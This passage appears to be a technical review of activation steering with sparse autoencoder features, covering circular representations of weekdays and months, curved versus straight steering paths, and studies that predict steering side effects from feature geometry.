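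But the shortest list is itself a very narrow SAE, and the narrowest SAEs have the most hedging. In the hedging study, Chanin and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs have more hedging than ordinary ones, so they reduce one distortion but increase another. Changing how much each list counts in the loss produced features that matched single concepts better, but it didn't eliminate either problem.

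### How much of a neighbourhood belongs to the model

How much of a topic one feature covers varies between SAEs. The number of neighbours the bridge feature has within a given angle depends on how many features the SAE has for San Francisco. Their cosine similarities to the bridge feature depend partly on whether the SAE gives the city its own feature or includes it in every landmark's feature. A difference in crowding between neighbourhoods from two SAEs could therefore reflect the SAEs more than the models.

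Bricken and colleagues give good reasons to think that the divisions still reflect something real in the model. Their base64 feature for digits makes another digit less likely to come next, because the tokenizer would usually have joined two digits into one token. The feature for letters doesn't have this effect. The small dictionary has a feature for the word "the" in mathematical writing, which makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The dictionary with 16,384 features has more specific versions of this feature, including one for machine learning that favours "dataset" and "classifier" and one for abstract algebra that favours "quotient" and "subgroup". An SAE is trained only on activations, not on the model's predictions, so these differences must come from the model.

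One explanation is that such features have similar directions because they have similar effects. For example, several features might fire on full stops in different kinds of text, but all of them would need to help the model predict a space and a capital letter. Giving them similar directions would therefore be useful to the model, whatever the size of the SAE.

Bricken and colleagues also trained SAEs on two transformers that differed only in their random starting points. The median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. The features are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run. But the comparison can't rule out distortions that the method produces every time, and absorption appears to be one of them.

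The evidence on predictions comes from a one-layer model, where researchers can read a feature's effect on the next word almost directly from its weights. For Llama, Ronge and colleagues published results for all five coffee features on only one prompt, and three of the features had nearly the same effect on it. Some splits may make little difference to what a model writes, or the difference may show only in other contexts, such as a scene in a café.

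The model represents passages about the bridge and passages about Alcatraz similarly whichever SAE is used, but the SAE determines whether that similarity appears as a shared San Francisco feature or as two landmark features with close directions. With a separate San Francisco feature, an experimenter could strengthen what is specific to the bridge without also strengthening the city, whereas steering with a combined feature would always strengthen both. Two SAEs trained on the same layer could therefore produce different amounts of spillover for the same concept. Steering the bridge with an ordinary SAE and then with a Matryoshka SAE would test this directly.

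## Days of the week: features that lie along a circle

An SAE gives every feature a single direction, but some concepts may not fit that format. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models arrange the seven days of the week in a circle, in the right order, and that two models use the circle to work out dates. If so, the features for Monday and Tuesday have similar directions because the two days are neighbours on the circle. Steering from Monday to Tuesday would then be a short step along the circle rather than spillover.

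### Rebuilding activations from one cluster

Engels and colleagues grouped SAE features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions and examined the shape of each group, without looking for calendar concepts in particular. For GPT-2 Small, they divided about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters. Their SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B had 65,536 features, too many for the same method, so they linked each feature to its two closest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters.

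They then ran text through the SAE, set every feature outside a chosen cluster C to zero, and added up the rest:

x̂_C = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, with the sum over the features i in C

This is the part of each activation that the cluster accounts for. They ignored tokens on which no feature in the cluster fired and plotted the rest along the few dimensions in which they varied most.

In GPT-2, one cluster arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and another did the same for the months, as in the word-list autoencoder. A third cluster put the years of the twentieth century in order. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral, where "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. The circles usually appeared in the second and third dimensions. The first dimension reflected how strongly the cluster was active overall, so the full shape is more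 like a cone.

### When two dimensions make one feature

Any two features plotted against each other fill a plane, so a two-dimensional picture alone doesn't prove that a model has a two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if one can rotate and shift its axes so that the new coordinates a and b meet either of two conditions:

- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Latitude and longitude are their example. Most place names have both, but knowing one says little about the other.
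- **Mixture:** the points come from two groups that never overlap, and in one of them b is always zero. Breeds of dog would be a mixture if each breed had its own axis, because a dog has only one breed.

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation is irreducible. Real data never satisfy such conditions exactly, so the team measured how nearly each cluster did. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, where

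I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

A separability index near zero means some rotation makes the coordinates almost independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow straight band across the plane. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

A circle does well on both tests. On a circle of radius 1, b must be 0 when a = 1, but 1 or −1 when a = 0, so the coordinates are never independent. A narrow band can hold at most two of seven evenly spaced points on the circle.

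When the team ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by a combination of the two scores, the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The tests therefore narrow the search well, but they are purely statistical, so a high score doesn't show that the model uses the shape for anything.

### Calendar arithmetic

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". They paired each starting day with every interval from one to seven days, and each starting month with every interval from one to twelve months.

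| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has both circles but did no better than guessing, so a model can evidently arrange concepts in a circle without being able to calculate with them.

In the list of individual answers, 13 of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays are the day just before the correct one. This could happen because neighbouring positions on a circle are easy to confuse, but miscounting by one would produce the same errors. Llama's mistakes don't follow this pattern, and more than half of them are "Tuesday".

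For Mistral and Llama, the team then changed the starting day inside the model. They trained a linear probe to map the activations at the day's token onto a circle, with day k at the point

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The researchers replaced the model's point on the circle with the point for another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. The averaging removed any other copy of the original day that might have influenced the answer. In early layers, moving the point had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. The effect faded after about layer 15, by which time the model had copied the day to the last token of the question.

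The cluster of SAE features was also useful for changing the model's answer. In layer 8 of Mistral, intervening with the ordinary probe put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.58 logits on average, or odds of about 13 to 1. Fitting the circle within the plane found from the SAE cluster gave 2.01 logits, or about 7 to 1. The ordinary layer 8 probe stopped working when applied two layers earlier, but the SAE version still moved the answer by 2.32 logits. These interventions show that the neighbouring features jointly describe a plane that the model uses, and they are much stronger evidence than a label taken from the texts on which a feature fires.

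### Seven points on a circle

Suppose the days are seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring days are about 51.4 degrees (360/7) apart. In practice the days may also share a component perpendicular to the circle, as in the cone that Engels and colleagues found. The right-hand column adds a shared component as long as the radius.

| Days apart | Angle | Cosine on the circle | Cosine with a shared component |
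|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.05 |

Monday is therefore close to Tuesday and Sunday but nearly opposite Thursday and Friday. A clustering method that follows links from neighbour to neighbour still groups all the days together, because each day has a cosine of 0.62 with the next, above the 0.5 cut-off the team used for Mistral.

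Now put Monday at (1, 0), which makes Wednesday (−0.22, 0.97), and steer a token that means Wednesday towards Monday.

| Change to "Wednesday" | Result | Length | Angle from Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1 | 103° |
| Add 1 × Monday | (0.78, 0.97) | 1.25 | 51° |
| Add 3 × Monday | (2.78, 0.97) | 2.94 | 19° |
| Add 10 × Monday | (9.78, 0.97) | 9.83 | 6° |
| Rotate back by two days | (1, 0) | 1 | 0° |

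Adding one unit of Monday turns Wednesday into Tuesday, slightly too strong. Adding ten units gets close to Monday's angle, but the point is now almost ten times as far from the centre as any real day. A rotation by an angle φ,

(x, y) → (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ),

leaves the length unchanged, so the point stays on the circle.

Strong steering can switch on neighbouring features that never fire together in ordinary text. Suppose each day has an SAE feature that fires when the reading along its direction exceeds 0.8. On an ordinary Monday, only the Monday feature fires, because the Tuesday and Sunday readings are 0.62. Adding ten units of the Monday direction to a Wednesday activation brings the readings to 9.8 for Monday, 6.9 for Tuesday and 5.3 for Sunday. All three features then fire, and the Tuesday and Sunday readings are more than five times the highest value a real day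 would produce.

Engels and colleagues also moved points off the circle in layer 5 of Mistral, from the centre out to twice the normal radius, and found that the model's answer depended mainly on the angle. Overshooting the circle may therefore do little to confuse the model at moderate strengths, though they didn't test anything close to ten times the radius.

This result fits a proposal in the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which responded to the work on circles. It suggested that a feature can have several dimensions and still count as linear if it meets two requirements:

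- **Composition as addition:** one can add the feature to other features to represent them together. It is enough for this if the circle's plane is perpendicular, or nearly so, to the directions of other features.
- **Intensity as scaling:** multiplying a point by a positive number changes only how strongly the feature is present. Every point on the curve then belongs to a ray from zero, and the meaning changes only with the angle.

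Under these rules, adding the Monday feature to a token that already means Monday only increases the intensity. Adding it to a token that means Wednesday changes both the intensity and the day, and the experimenter can't control the two separately. Anthropic presented the proposal as an early idea and expected the definitions to change.

### Many features on one curve

The sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from learning just two features for the week, even though two directions are enough to describe a circle, because most days would need both features at once. Engels and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a single circle. An SAE with two features used both on every point, but when it had ten, the features spread out around the circle and only some of them fired on any one point.

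The ten features now cover the circle, each responding to one stretch of it. Their exact positions are arbitrary, since rotating them all by the same angle would work just as well. One feature might respond most to Monday and another to a point between Tuesday and Wednesday. A larger dictionary can cover the circle with more features, which is a form of feature splitting.

Tiling is a more convincing description if positions between the named days also mean something. *Circuits Updates* gave the example of "midnight on Tuesday", which should lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" in Mistral. The early phrases shifted towards the day before, and the late ones towards the day after. So at least in this model, the circle represents time more finely than seven separate labels would.

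Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, asked how SAEs represent such curves and surfaces, or manifolds, in general. They distinguish three outcomes:

- **Capture:** a small fixed group of features, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold needs, rebuilds all of it accurately.
- **Shattering:** different features cover different parts, and hardly any are active together.
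- **Dilution:** many features with overlapping ranges cover the manifold, and no small group is sufficient.

They first made artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and trained SAEs with different limits on the number of active features. A very low limit led to shattering. The SAEs came closest to capture at about four active features, and higher limits diluted the shapes.

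For a realistic test, Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They collected activations for concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, age, colour and the time of the week, and counted how many features it took to rebuild each manifold. Accuracy kept improving as they added features well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. None of the SAEs captured the manifolds compactly, and the researchers conclude that SAEs dilute the manifolds. A circle is hard to capture because feature activations can't be negative, so two features can cover a full circle only if the SAE's constant term shifts it. But the SAEs used far more extra features than this would explain.

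Several SAEs had features for the last digit of a year, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade. Steering a sentence about 1923 with the feature for years ending in 7 would presumably make both 1917 and 1927 more likely, which would look like spillover between years that aren't neighbours.

The study also gives a reason to doubt cosine similarity as a way of finding a manifold's features. Bhalla and colleagues compared it with several measures based on which features fire together. One was the Ising model, borrowed from physics, which describes the probability of a whole pattern of firing:

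p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ), with the left-hand sum over pairs i < j

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i fires and −1 if it doesn't. hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires, and Jᵢⱼ for how strongly features i and j tend to fire together or exclude each other, after accounting for all the other features. Features that cover different parts of a curve may exclude each other, so a strongly negative J is as useful a clue as a strongly positive one.

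The team took the three most important features for each of three manifolds: days, colours and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simple measure of co-activation clearly sorted the nine features into their groups, but the cosines between decoder directions did not. Engels and colleagues did find the weekdays by cosine, and the seven-point circle suggests how both results could be right. If the three day features stood for Monday, Wednesday and Friday, their cosines would be −0.22, −0.22 and −0.90, so cosine would not group them. A method that includes all seven days can connect these three through Tuesday and Thursday. The test is small, with only nine features, but it shows that features belonging to the same manifold needn't be close in direction.

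Bhalla and colleagues also compared SAEs trained on the same layer. The decoder directions of individual features matched poorly across SAEs, but the activations of all the features on a given manifold matched much better. The curve is therefore more stable than the individual features that cover it, and an experimenter who steers with one feature is relying on the less stable of the two.

### Steering along the curve

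Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering with one feature often works badly because it pushes activations off the manifold, but they didn't test this by steering with SAE features. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes something similar in its model of steering, where the damage grows as the activation leaves its typical region.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared curved and straight steering directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and averaged the layer 28 activations of all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the activation with a series of 50 points, either along the curve or along the straight line

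(1 − t) h₀ + t h₁, for t from 0 to 1

where h₀ and h₁ are the averages for the two answers.

On the curve, the model's prediction moved through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight line, it tended to jump between days that aren't adjacent, which the researchers call teleportation. The seven-point circle shows why, because the angle along a straight line from Monday to Thursday changes slowly near the ends and quickly in the middle. Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day for only 29 per cent of the line, compared with 67 per cent of the path along the circle. In that 29 per cent, the point is less than 0.36 of a radius from the centre, so the signal for any day is weak. In the experiment, words unrelated to the question sometimes became more likely than any single answer near the midpoint.

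Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary predictions and measured how far the steered predictions strayed from it. The table also gives the correlation between distances along this prediction curve and distances between activations, measured either along the activation curve or in a straight line.

| Task | Deviation, curved path | Deviation, straight path | Correlation, curved distance | Correlation, straight distance |
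|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The curved path kept predictions about 2.8 times closer to normal on average. When the team searched for activations that would make the predictions change in the natural order, the paths they found bent in roughly the same way as the fitted curve.

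These gains all occur between the endpoints of the path. The curved and straight paths start and end at the same averages, so someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday could jump directly to the end. The usual practice of adding a large multiple of one direction may never land on the curve, so if anything, the comparison makes straight steering look better than it usually is.

The experiment closest to a spillover test used a five-by-five grid of arbitrary words. The model learned the layout from its prompt, which contained a long random walk between neighbouring words. Wurgaft and colleagues could move the model's position up or down the grid by steering along the fitted surface, while its left-right position stayed about the same. Steering in a straight line again made the position jump between distant squares. They show these results in plots but don't report how much the left-right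 position changed.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) found a clearer side effect of steering in a straight line. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers from a bell curve, until its predictions for the next number had about the same mean and spread as the list. They then tried to raise the mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the spread at 100, using the difference between activations for means of 300 and 700. Straight steering moved the mean but also widened the spread considerably. Steering along the curve formed by the activations kept the spread much closer to 100. A straight line between two activations may produce something like a blend of their predictions. An equal blend of predictions centred on 300 and 700, each with a spread of 100, would have a mean of 500 and a spread of √(100² + 200²), or about 224.

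The wider spread is a form of spillover, and choosing a different path reduced it even though the target was the same.

Both experiments measured only next-token predictions, so they don't show whether curved steering improves the text a model writes. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) had models write text, steering two small ones, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini, towards traits such as power-seeking and enthusiasm. Their method maps activations into a space of polynomial combinations, adds a straight steering vector there, and maps the result back, which bends the path. A judge model rated many emotional traits as stronger with this method than with straight steering, but that doesn't show that the text was better or that there was less spillover.

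The evidence that these traits lie on curves is also weaker than for weekdays. Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations and divided the distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the autoencoder's codes. They treat a ratio other than 1 as a sign of curvature. But an autoencoder that shrank a flat space to a third of its size would give a ratio of 3, unless one corrected for scale.

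### Landmarks and foods have no obvious order

Weekdays, numbers and temperatures are unusually easy to study because everyone knows their order. Wurgaft and colleagues used that order to fit their curves, and they leave concepts such as refusal and flattery to future work. A moment can fall between Monday and Tuesday, but it is hard to say what concept would lie halfway between coffee and tea, or between the Golden Gate Bridge and Alcatraz. Sarfati and colleagues likewise wouldn't expect cats, dogs, horses and raccoons to form a continuous series.

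Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 500 clusters in GPT-2 and 2,000 in Mistral and found no other shapes as clear as the calendar circles. This suggests that simple curves may be rare, but they don't know whether few such shapes exist, most have more than two dimensions, or the clustering missed them.

A model may represent where landmarks are on a map, but by the definition that Engels and colleagues use, latitude and longitude are separate features that happen to occur together. Geography also only partly explained the bridge feature's neighbours in Claude 3 Sonnet. They seem better described as a loose group of tourist destinations, which resemble one another in many different ways, than as points along a curve.

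Political opinions may be an intermediate case. Bhalla and colleagues found that texts with different political leanings lie along a line in Llama, and that several SAE features each cover part of it. If Claude 3 Sonnet has a similar line, its pro-life feature could cover part of that line, and steering with it would shift the model's general political leaning. That would explain why the feature also changed answers about immigration. To test this, researchers could fit the line using texts on subjects other than abortion and immigration, then check whether steering with the pro-life feature moves the model's activations along it.

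## Predicting and reducing side effects from the geometry of features

Most concepts have no known curve to steer along, so people who steer them need another way to predict side effects. At present, they mostly try a range of strengths and read the output. If steering one feature affects others because their directions are close, the cosines between an SAE's decoder vectors should partly predict the side effects, and these can be computed without running the model. Three studies from 2026 tested predictions made before any steering, but only two tried to predict side effects.

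### Crowded features need less steering

In the remaining study, *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) predicted how strongly one has to steer a feature to get a fixed effect, in this case an increase in refusals. They picked SAE features that fire more often on prompts about risky subjects than on neutral text, and added each feature's direction at strengths from 0.25 to 20. For each feature, they recorded the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate on 100 such prompts by 10 percentage points.

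They compared this strength with two properties of the decoder directions. One is a feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature. The other, neighbour density, is its average cosine similarity with its 50 closest neighbours.

In Gemma 2 9B, features in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need less steering, with a rank correlation of −0.546 between neighbour density and the required strength. The relationship was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where the strongest correlation was −0.266, for the highest cosine. It also weakened in layers close to the output.

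Khan and colleagues also tested whether geometry could separate features that needed a strength of 3 or less from those that needed more. They scored this by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen easy feature ahead of a randomly chosen hard one. The scores ranged from 0.610 to 0.822, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Geometry could therefore give experimenters a rough order in which to try features, but a regression on the same measures explained almost none of the variation in the strength needed.

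One explanation is that steering a crowded feature also strengthens its neighbours, some of which promote refusal too. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easy features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as those of hard features. But the team computed that direction by averaging the selected features. The easy features may lie closer to that average, and their own directions could then explain the effect without the neighbours.

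The relationship partly failed in Qwen3 8B. Among the 98 features that reached the threshold, geometry had almost no correlation with the required strength. When the team included the 15 that never reached it, the correlation became positive, at about 0.28, because those 15 tended to be crowded. The team concludes that geometry still predicts whether a feature can be steered. However, the correlation runs in the opposite direction from the one in Gemma, so applying the Gemma rule to Qwen3 would favour the wrong features.

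The team didn't measure spillover, leaving that to future work. Even if the explanation about neighbours is right, crowded features needn't cause more spillover in practice. They would cause more at any given strength, but the experimenter may be able to steer them with less strength. Suppose a crowded feature has an average cosine of 0.25 with its neighbours and needs a strength of 3, while an isolated one has an average cosine of 0.15 and needs a strength of 5. Steering either one then raises the reading along a typical neighbour by 0.75.

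### Which features steer cleanly

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* covers 300 SAE features in each of four models. The experiment added each feature's decoder direction at strength 1 to the last token of many different texts, and measured two things:

- **Stability:** whether the feature changes the model's next-word scores in the same way in different texts. It is the average cosine between the change in each text and the mean change over all texts.
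- **Collateral spread:** how many features in a later layer's SAE change by more than a small threshold.

The predictors came from four sources: the geometry of the SAE's weights, the feature's usual activations, which features it fires with, and how strongly its direction would affect the next-word scores if it went straight to the output. The study combined them in a regression and tested it on features not used to fit it. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured values. The regression does not use the size of the feature's activations.

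| Model | Stability, geometry only | Stability, combined | Spread, geometry only | Spread, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The forecasts are moderately good, but the best single predictor differs between models. In GPT-2 Small, it was crowding. Features with closer neighbours changed more features downstream, with a correlation of 0.47. In Pythia-70M, geometry barely predicted spread, and the direct effect on next-word scores was the best predictor, as it was in Llama. The procedure of fitting a regression to each model's own features transferred between models, but a rule learned on GPT-2 would be of little use elsewhere.

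The study ranked new features by how cleanly they were predicted to steer, then steered the best and worst groups on fresh texts. It divided collateral spread by the size of the feature's overall effect. In GPT-2 Small, the best group was more stable than the worst and had 13 per cent less spread. The only clear improvement was in stability for Pythia-70M and in spread, by 26 per cent, for Llama. In Gemma, spread was only 4 per cent lower. With a Llama SAE that had four times as many features, the predictions still worked, but choosing features by them helped less reliably.

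Collateral spread is a loose measure of spillover. If steering a bridge feature activates a bridge feature in a later layer, the later feature counts as collateral, just as an Alcatraz feature would. A feature could therefore score badly because later layers use many features to represent the intended concept. The steering strength was also low. Louapre needed a strength of about 8 before his Eiffel Tower feature changed how a closely related Llama model described itself, and in GPT-2 the advantage in spread had already weakened at a strength of 2.

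### Sixty-seven behaviours, each steered in turn

A more direct approach is to steer a model towards one behaviour and score its output for all the others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) does this for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, initiative and refusal, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. Its steering vectors are differences between average activations, not SAE features.

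They arranged the results in a matrix, with a row for each behaviour they steered and a column for each behaviour they scored. To fill one entry, they steered at five strengths, generated four answers per prompt at each strength, and had a judge model score every answer from 1 to 4 on the behaviour in question. They then fitted a straight line to the scores. If s is the score at strength a, and ā is the average strength, the slope is

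slope = Σ (a − ā) s / Σ (a − ā)²

The entry is the average of these slopes over 96 prompts.

Suppose an experimenter steers towards conciseness at strengths 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the average scores for expertise are 2.7, 2.4, 2.3, 2.2 and 1.9. The numerator of the least-squares slope is −2 × 2.7 − 2.4 + 2.2 + 2 × 1.9 = −1.8 and the denominator is 10, so the slope is −0.18. Over the range of four units, the fitted line for expertise falls by 0.72 points.

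Between a third and a half of all pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so these effects don't come from disturbing the model in general. About 64 per cent of the variation in the matrix followed a single pattern, in which behaviours typical of elaborate answers rose together while conciseness fell, or the reverse. Answer length accounted for at most 19 per cent of the measured effects.

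Cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23 per cent. Comparing a steering vector with the refusal direction is a widely used check, but a higher cosine similarity did not go with a larger measured effect on refusal.

Cosine similarity can't fully predict side effects, partly because it is the same in both directions and side effects often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases.

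This doesn't rule out overlap as the cause. The direction that produces a behaviour may differ from the one along which later layers recognise it, as with an SAE feature's decoder and encoder. The following directions, made up for illustration, reproduce the example:

| Behaviour | Steering direction | Direction that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0.3, 0.95) | (0.3, 0.95) |

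The steering directions for thoroughness and disclosure have a cosine of 0.3. Steering towards thoroughness at strength 1 raises the reading for disclosure by 0.3. Steering towards disclosure lowers the reading for thoroughness by 0.33 (0.3 × 0.8 − 0.95 × 0.6 = −0.33).

The forecast that Ong and colleagues propose uses the same distinction. From at most about 2,000 unsteered answers per model, they fitted two things. A matrix W predicts the activation four or five layers after the steered layer from the activation at the steered layer. A linear probe rⱼ at that later layer predicts the judge's score for behaviour j. The forecast for steering with vector vᵢ is then

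forecast = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Here W maps the steering vector forward through the layers, and the probe converts the result into an expected change in behaviour j. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for behaviours whose own side effects were not used to fit the method. It covers only target behaviours that the probes could detect reasonably well.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
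|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Cosine after whitening | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe on the real change in activations | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Side effects of the closest behaviour already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Repeat of the measurement | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

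The full forecast got the sign right for 68 to 78 per cent of the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. It was less useful for finding the largest effects, whose size depended mostly on how easily the affected behaviour moves under any steering.

Using the actual change in activations instead of W's prediction clearly helped in only one model. The team attributes most of the remaining error to imperfect probes. That is plausible, but a probe also can't detect what happens after its own layer, including the effect of the model reading its own steered text.

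Cosine similarity was much better at predicting one behaviour's side effects from another's. Copying the side effects of the behaviour with the most similar steering vector gave correlations of about 0.5, though this requires having already measured that behaviour's side effects. So steering along two close directions tends to have similar effects on everything else, even though closeness is a poor predictor of how much steering one will change the other. On that evidence, a bridge feature and an Alcatraz feature might both bring up fog and ferries without bringing up each other.

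Cosine similarity predicted side effects much better in the experiments of Kozlowski and colleagues, who changed only one word's vector and measured only the next token. Ong and colleagues steered every token and scored whole answers, which gives later layers and the generated text far more opportunity to add other effects. Their scores also depend heavily on the model used as the judge. A second model's scores closely matched the judge's, but human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of fifteen behaviours.

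### Overlap that features use and overlap that they don't

Cosine also ignores how often two features are active and how strongly. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine all of this in a quantity they call effective interference. For decoder directions of length one, it is

Iᵢⱼ = cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) × (how often both are active) × (average product of their activations when both are)

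The squared length of an SAE's reconstruction includes a term for each pair of active features whose directions overlap. If only two features are active, at 3 and 2, and the cosine between their directions is 0.3, the squared length is 9 + 4 + 2 × 0.3 × 3 × 2 = 16.6. The overlap contributes the last term, 3.6. This term is always zero for features that never fire on the same token, such as those for Monday and Tuesday, however close their directions are.

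Effective interference can also be the same for two features that often activate together weakly and two that rarely activate together but do so strongly. With a cosine of 0.3, a pair scores 0.03 if both features are active on 10 per cent of tokens with an average product of 1, or on 0.1 per cent of tokens with an average product of 100. Costa and Tolooshams therefore report the cosine, the frequency and the average product as well as the combined score.

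In several kinds of SAE trained on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the overlap between decoder directions increased across the dictionary during training, while effective interference fell from its peak. Training was reducing the overlap mainly between features that fire together, so someone who tracked only cosines would wrongly conclude that interference was growing.

The result changed when the encoder could use different directions from the decoder, as in most SAEs. Pairs that often fired strongly together then tended to have positive cosines between their decoder directions. Their encoders barely responded to each other's decoder directions, so these directions could overlap without one feature falsely activating the other. This supports the earlier suggestion that cosines between decoders can overstate how much steering one feature activates its neighbour in the SAE. It is also evidence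 that some close features fire on the same token, but these pairs were chosen because they fire together, so the result doesn't show how a typical close pair behaves.

A low effective interference score doesn't mean a feature is safe to steer. Costa and Tolooshams caution that the score describes the reconstruction, not the model's behaviour. It is also an average over ordinary text, and strong steering can jointly activate features that never fire together in that text, such as those for Monday and Tuesday.

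### Adding the neighbours on purpose

Neighbours can also help with steering. If an SAE has split a concept into several features, steering with only some of them leaves part of the concept out. Some existing methods steer with many features at once. They score each feature by how differently it behaves on texts with and without the desired property, and keep the highest scorers. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, modify these methods by keeping fewer of the top features and filling the remaining places with their closest neighbours from a larger pool. A neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the nearest kept feature gets 0.3 times its usual strength.

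They tested this with four scoring methods and three tasks in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B. The tasks were changing the sentiment of a text, making text less toxic, and controlling which source of knowledge the model relies on when sources conflict. The success rate rose in all 24 combinations of method, task and model, by about 1.4 percentage points on average. The largest gain was for reducing toxicity in Llama, where the rate rose 4.5 points, from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent. Fluency hardly changed. Most combinations also improved slightly in Gemma 3 12B.

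The neighbours themselves seem to matter. In one test on toxicity, replacing them with random features from the pool lowered success rates by 2.0 to 6.1 points. Neighbourhoods that were too large weakened the effect, so the number of neighbours needs tuning.

The features it selected suggest that cosine similarity can be a poor guide to how related two features are. A feature for strong frustration had a neighbour for profanity, with a cosine of only 0.20. A feature for differing perspectives in relationships had much closer neighbours, at 0.54 and 0.44, but these were labelled as being about women's health at work and programming errors. The labels may be poor, as with the coffee features, but if they are accurate, the closest neighbours in these examples were among the least related.

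Liu and colleagues measured success and fluency, but not spillover. Adding the neighbouring profanity feature to a vector meant to control anger helps when the aim is to make text less toxic, but the change in swearing would be a side effect for someone who wanted only to reduce anger.

### Splitting a steering vector into parts

A vector made from the difference between two kinds of text usually contains everything that distinguishes them. Subtracting general instructions and answers from medical ones gives a direction that mixes diseases, treatments, research and cell biology. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such a mixture. They matched each token's activation from the medical texts with the most similar one from the general texts, subtracted the two, and trained an SAE with only 16 features on the differences. Language models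 labelled the directions by steering with them, and discarded those that were unclear, off topic or duplicates.

To test how consistently each direction added the same concept, the team steered answers to 128 general instructions and had a judge name the main concept that steering had added to each. They then measured how similar the names' text embeddings were to one another. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the original medical vector scored between 0.14 and 0.21, while its parts averaged between 0.33 and 0.46. At one layer of Qwen, the original brought up topics as different as immune signalling and the fuel consumption of heavy traffic, while one of its parts mostly brought up diseases.

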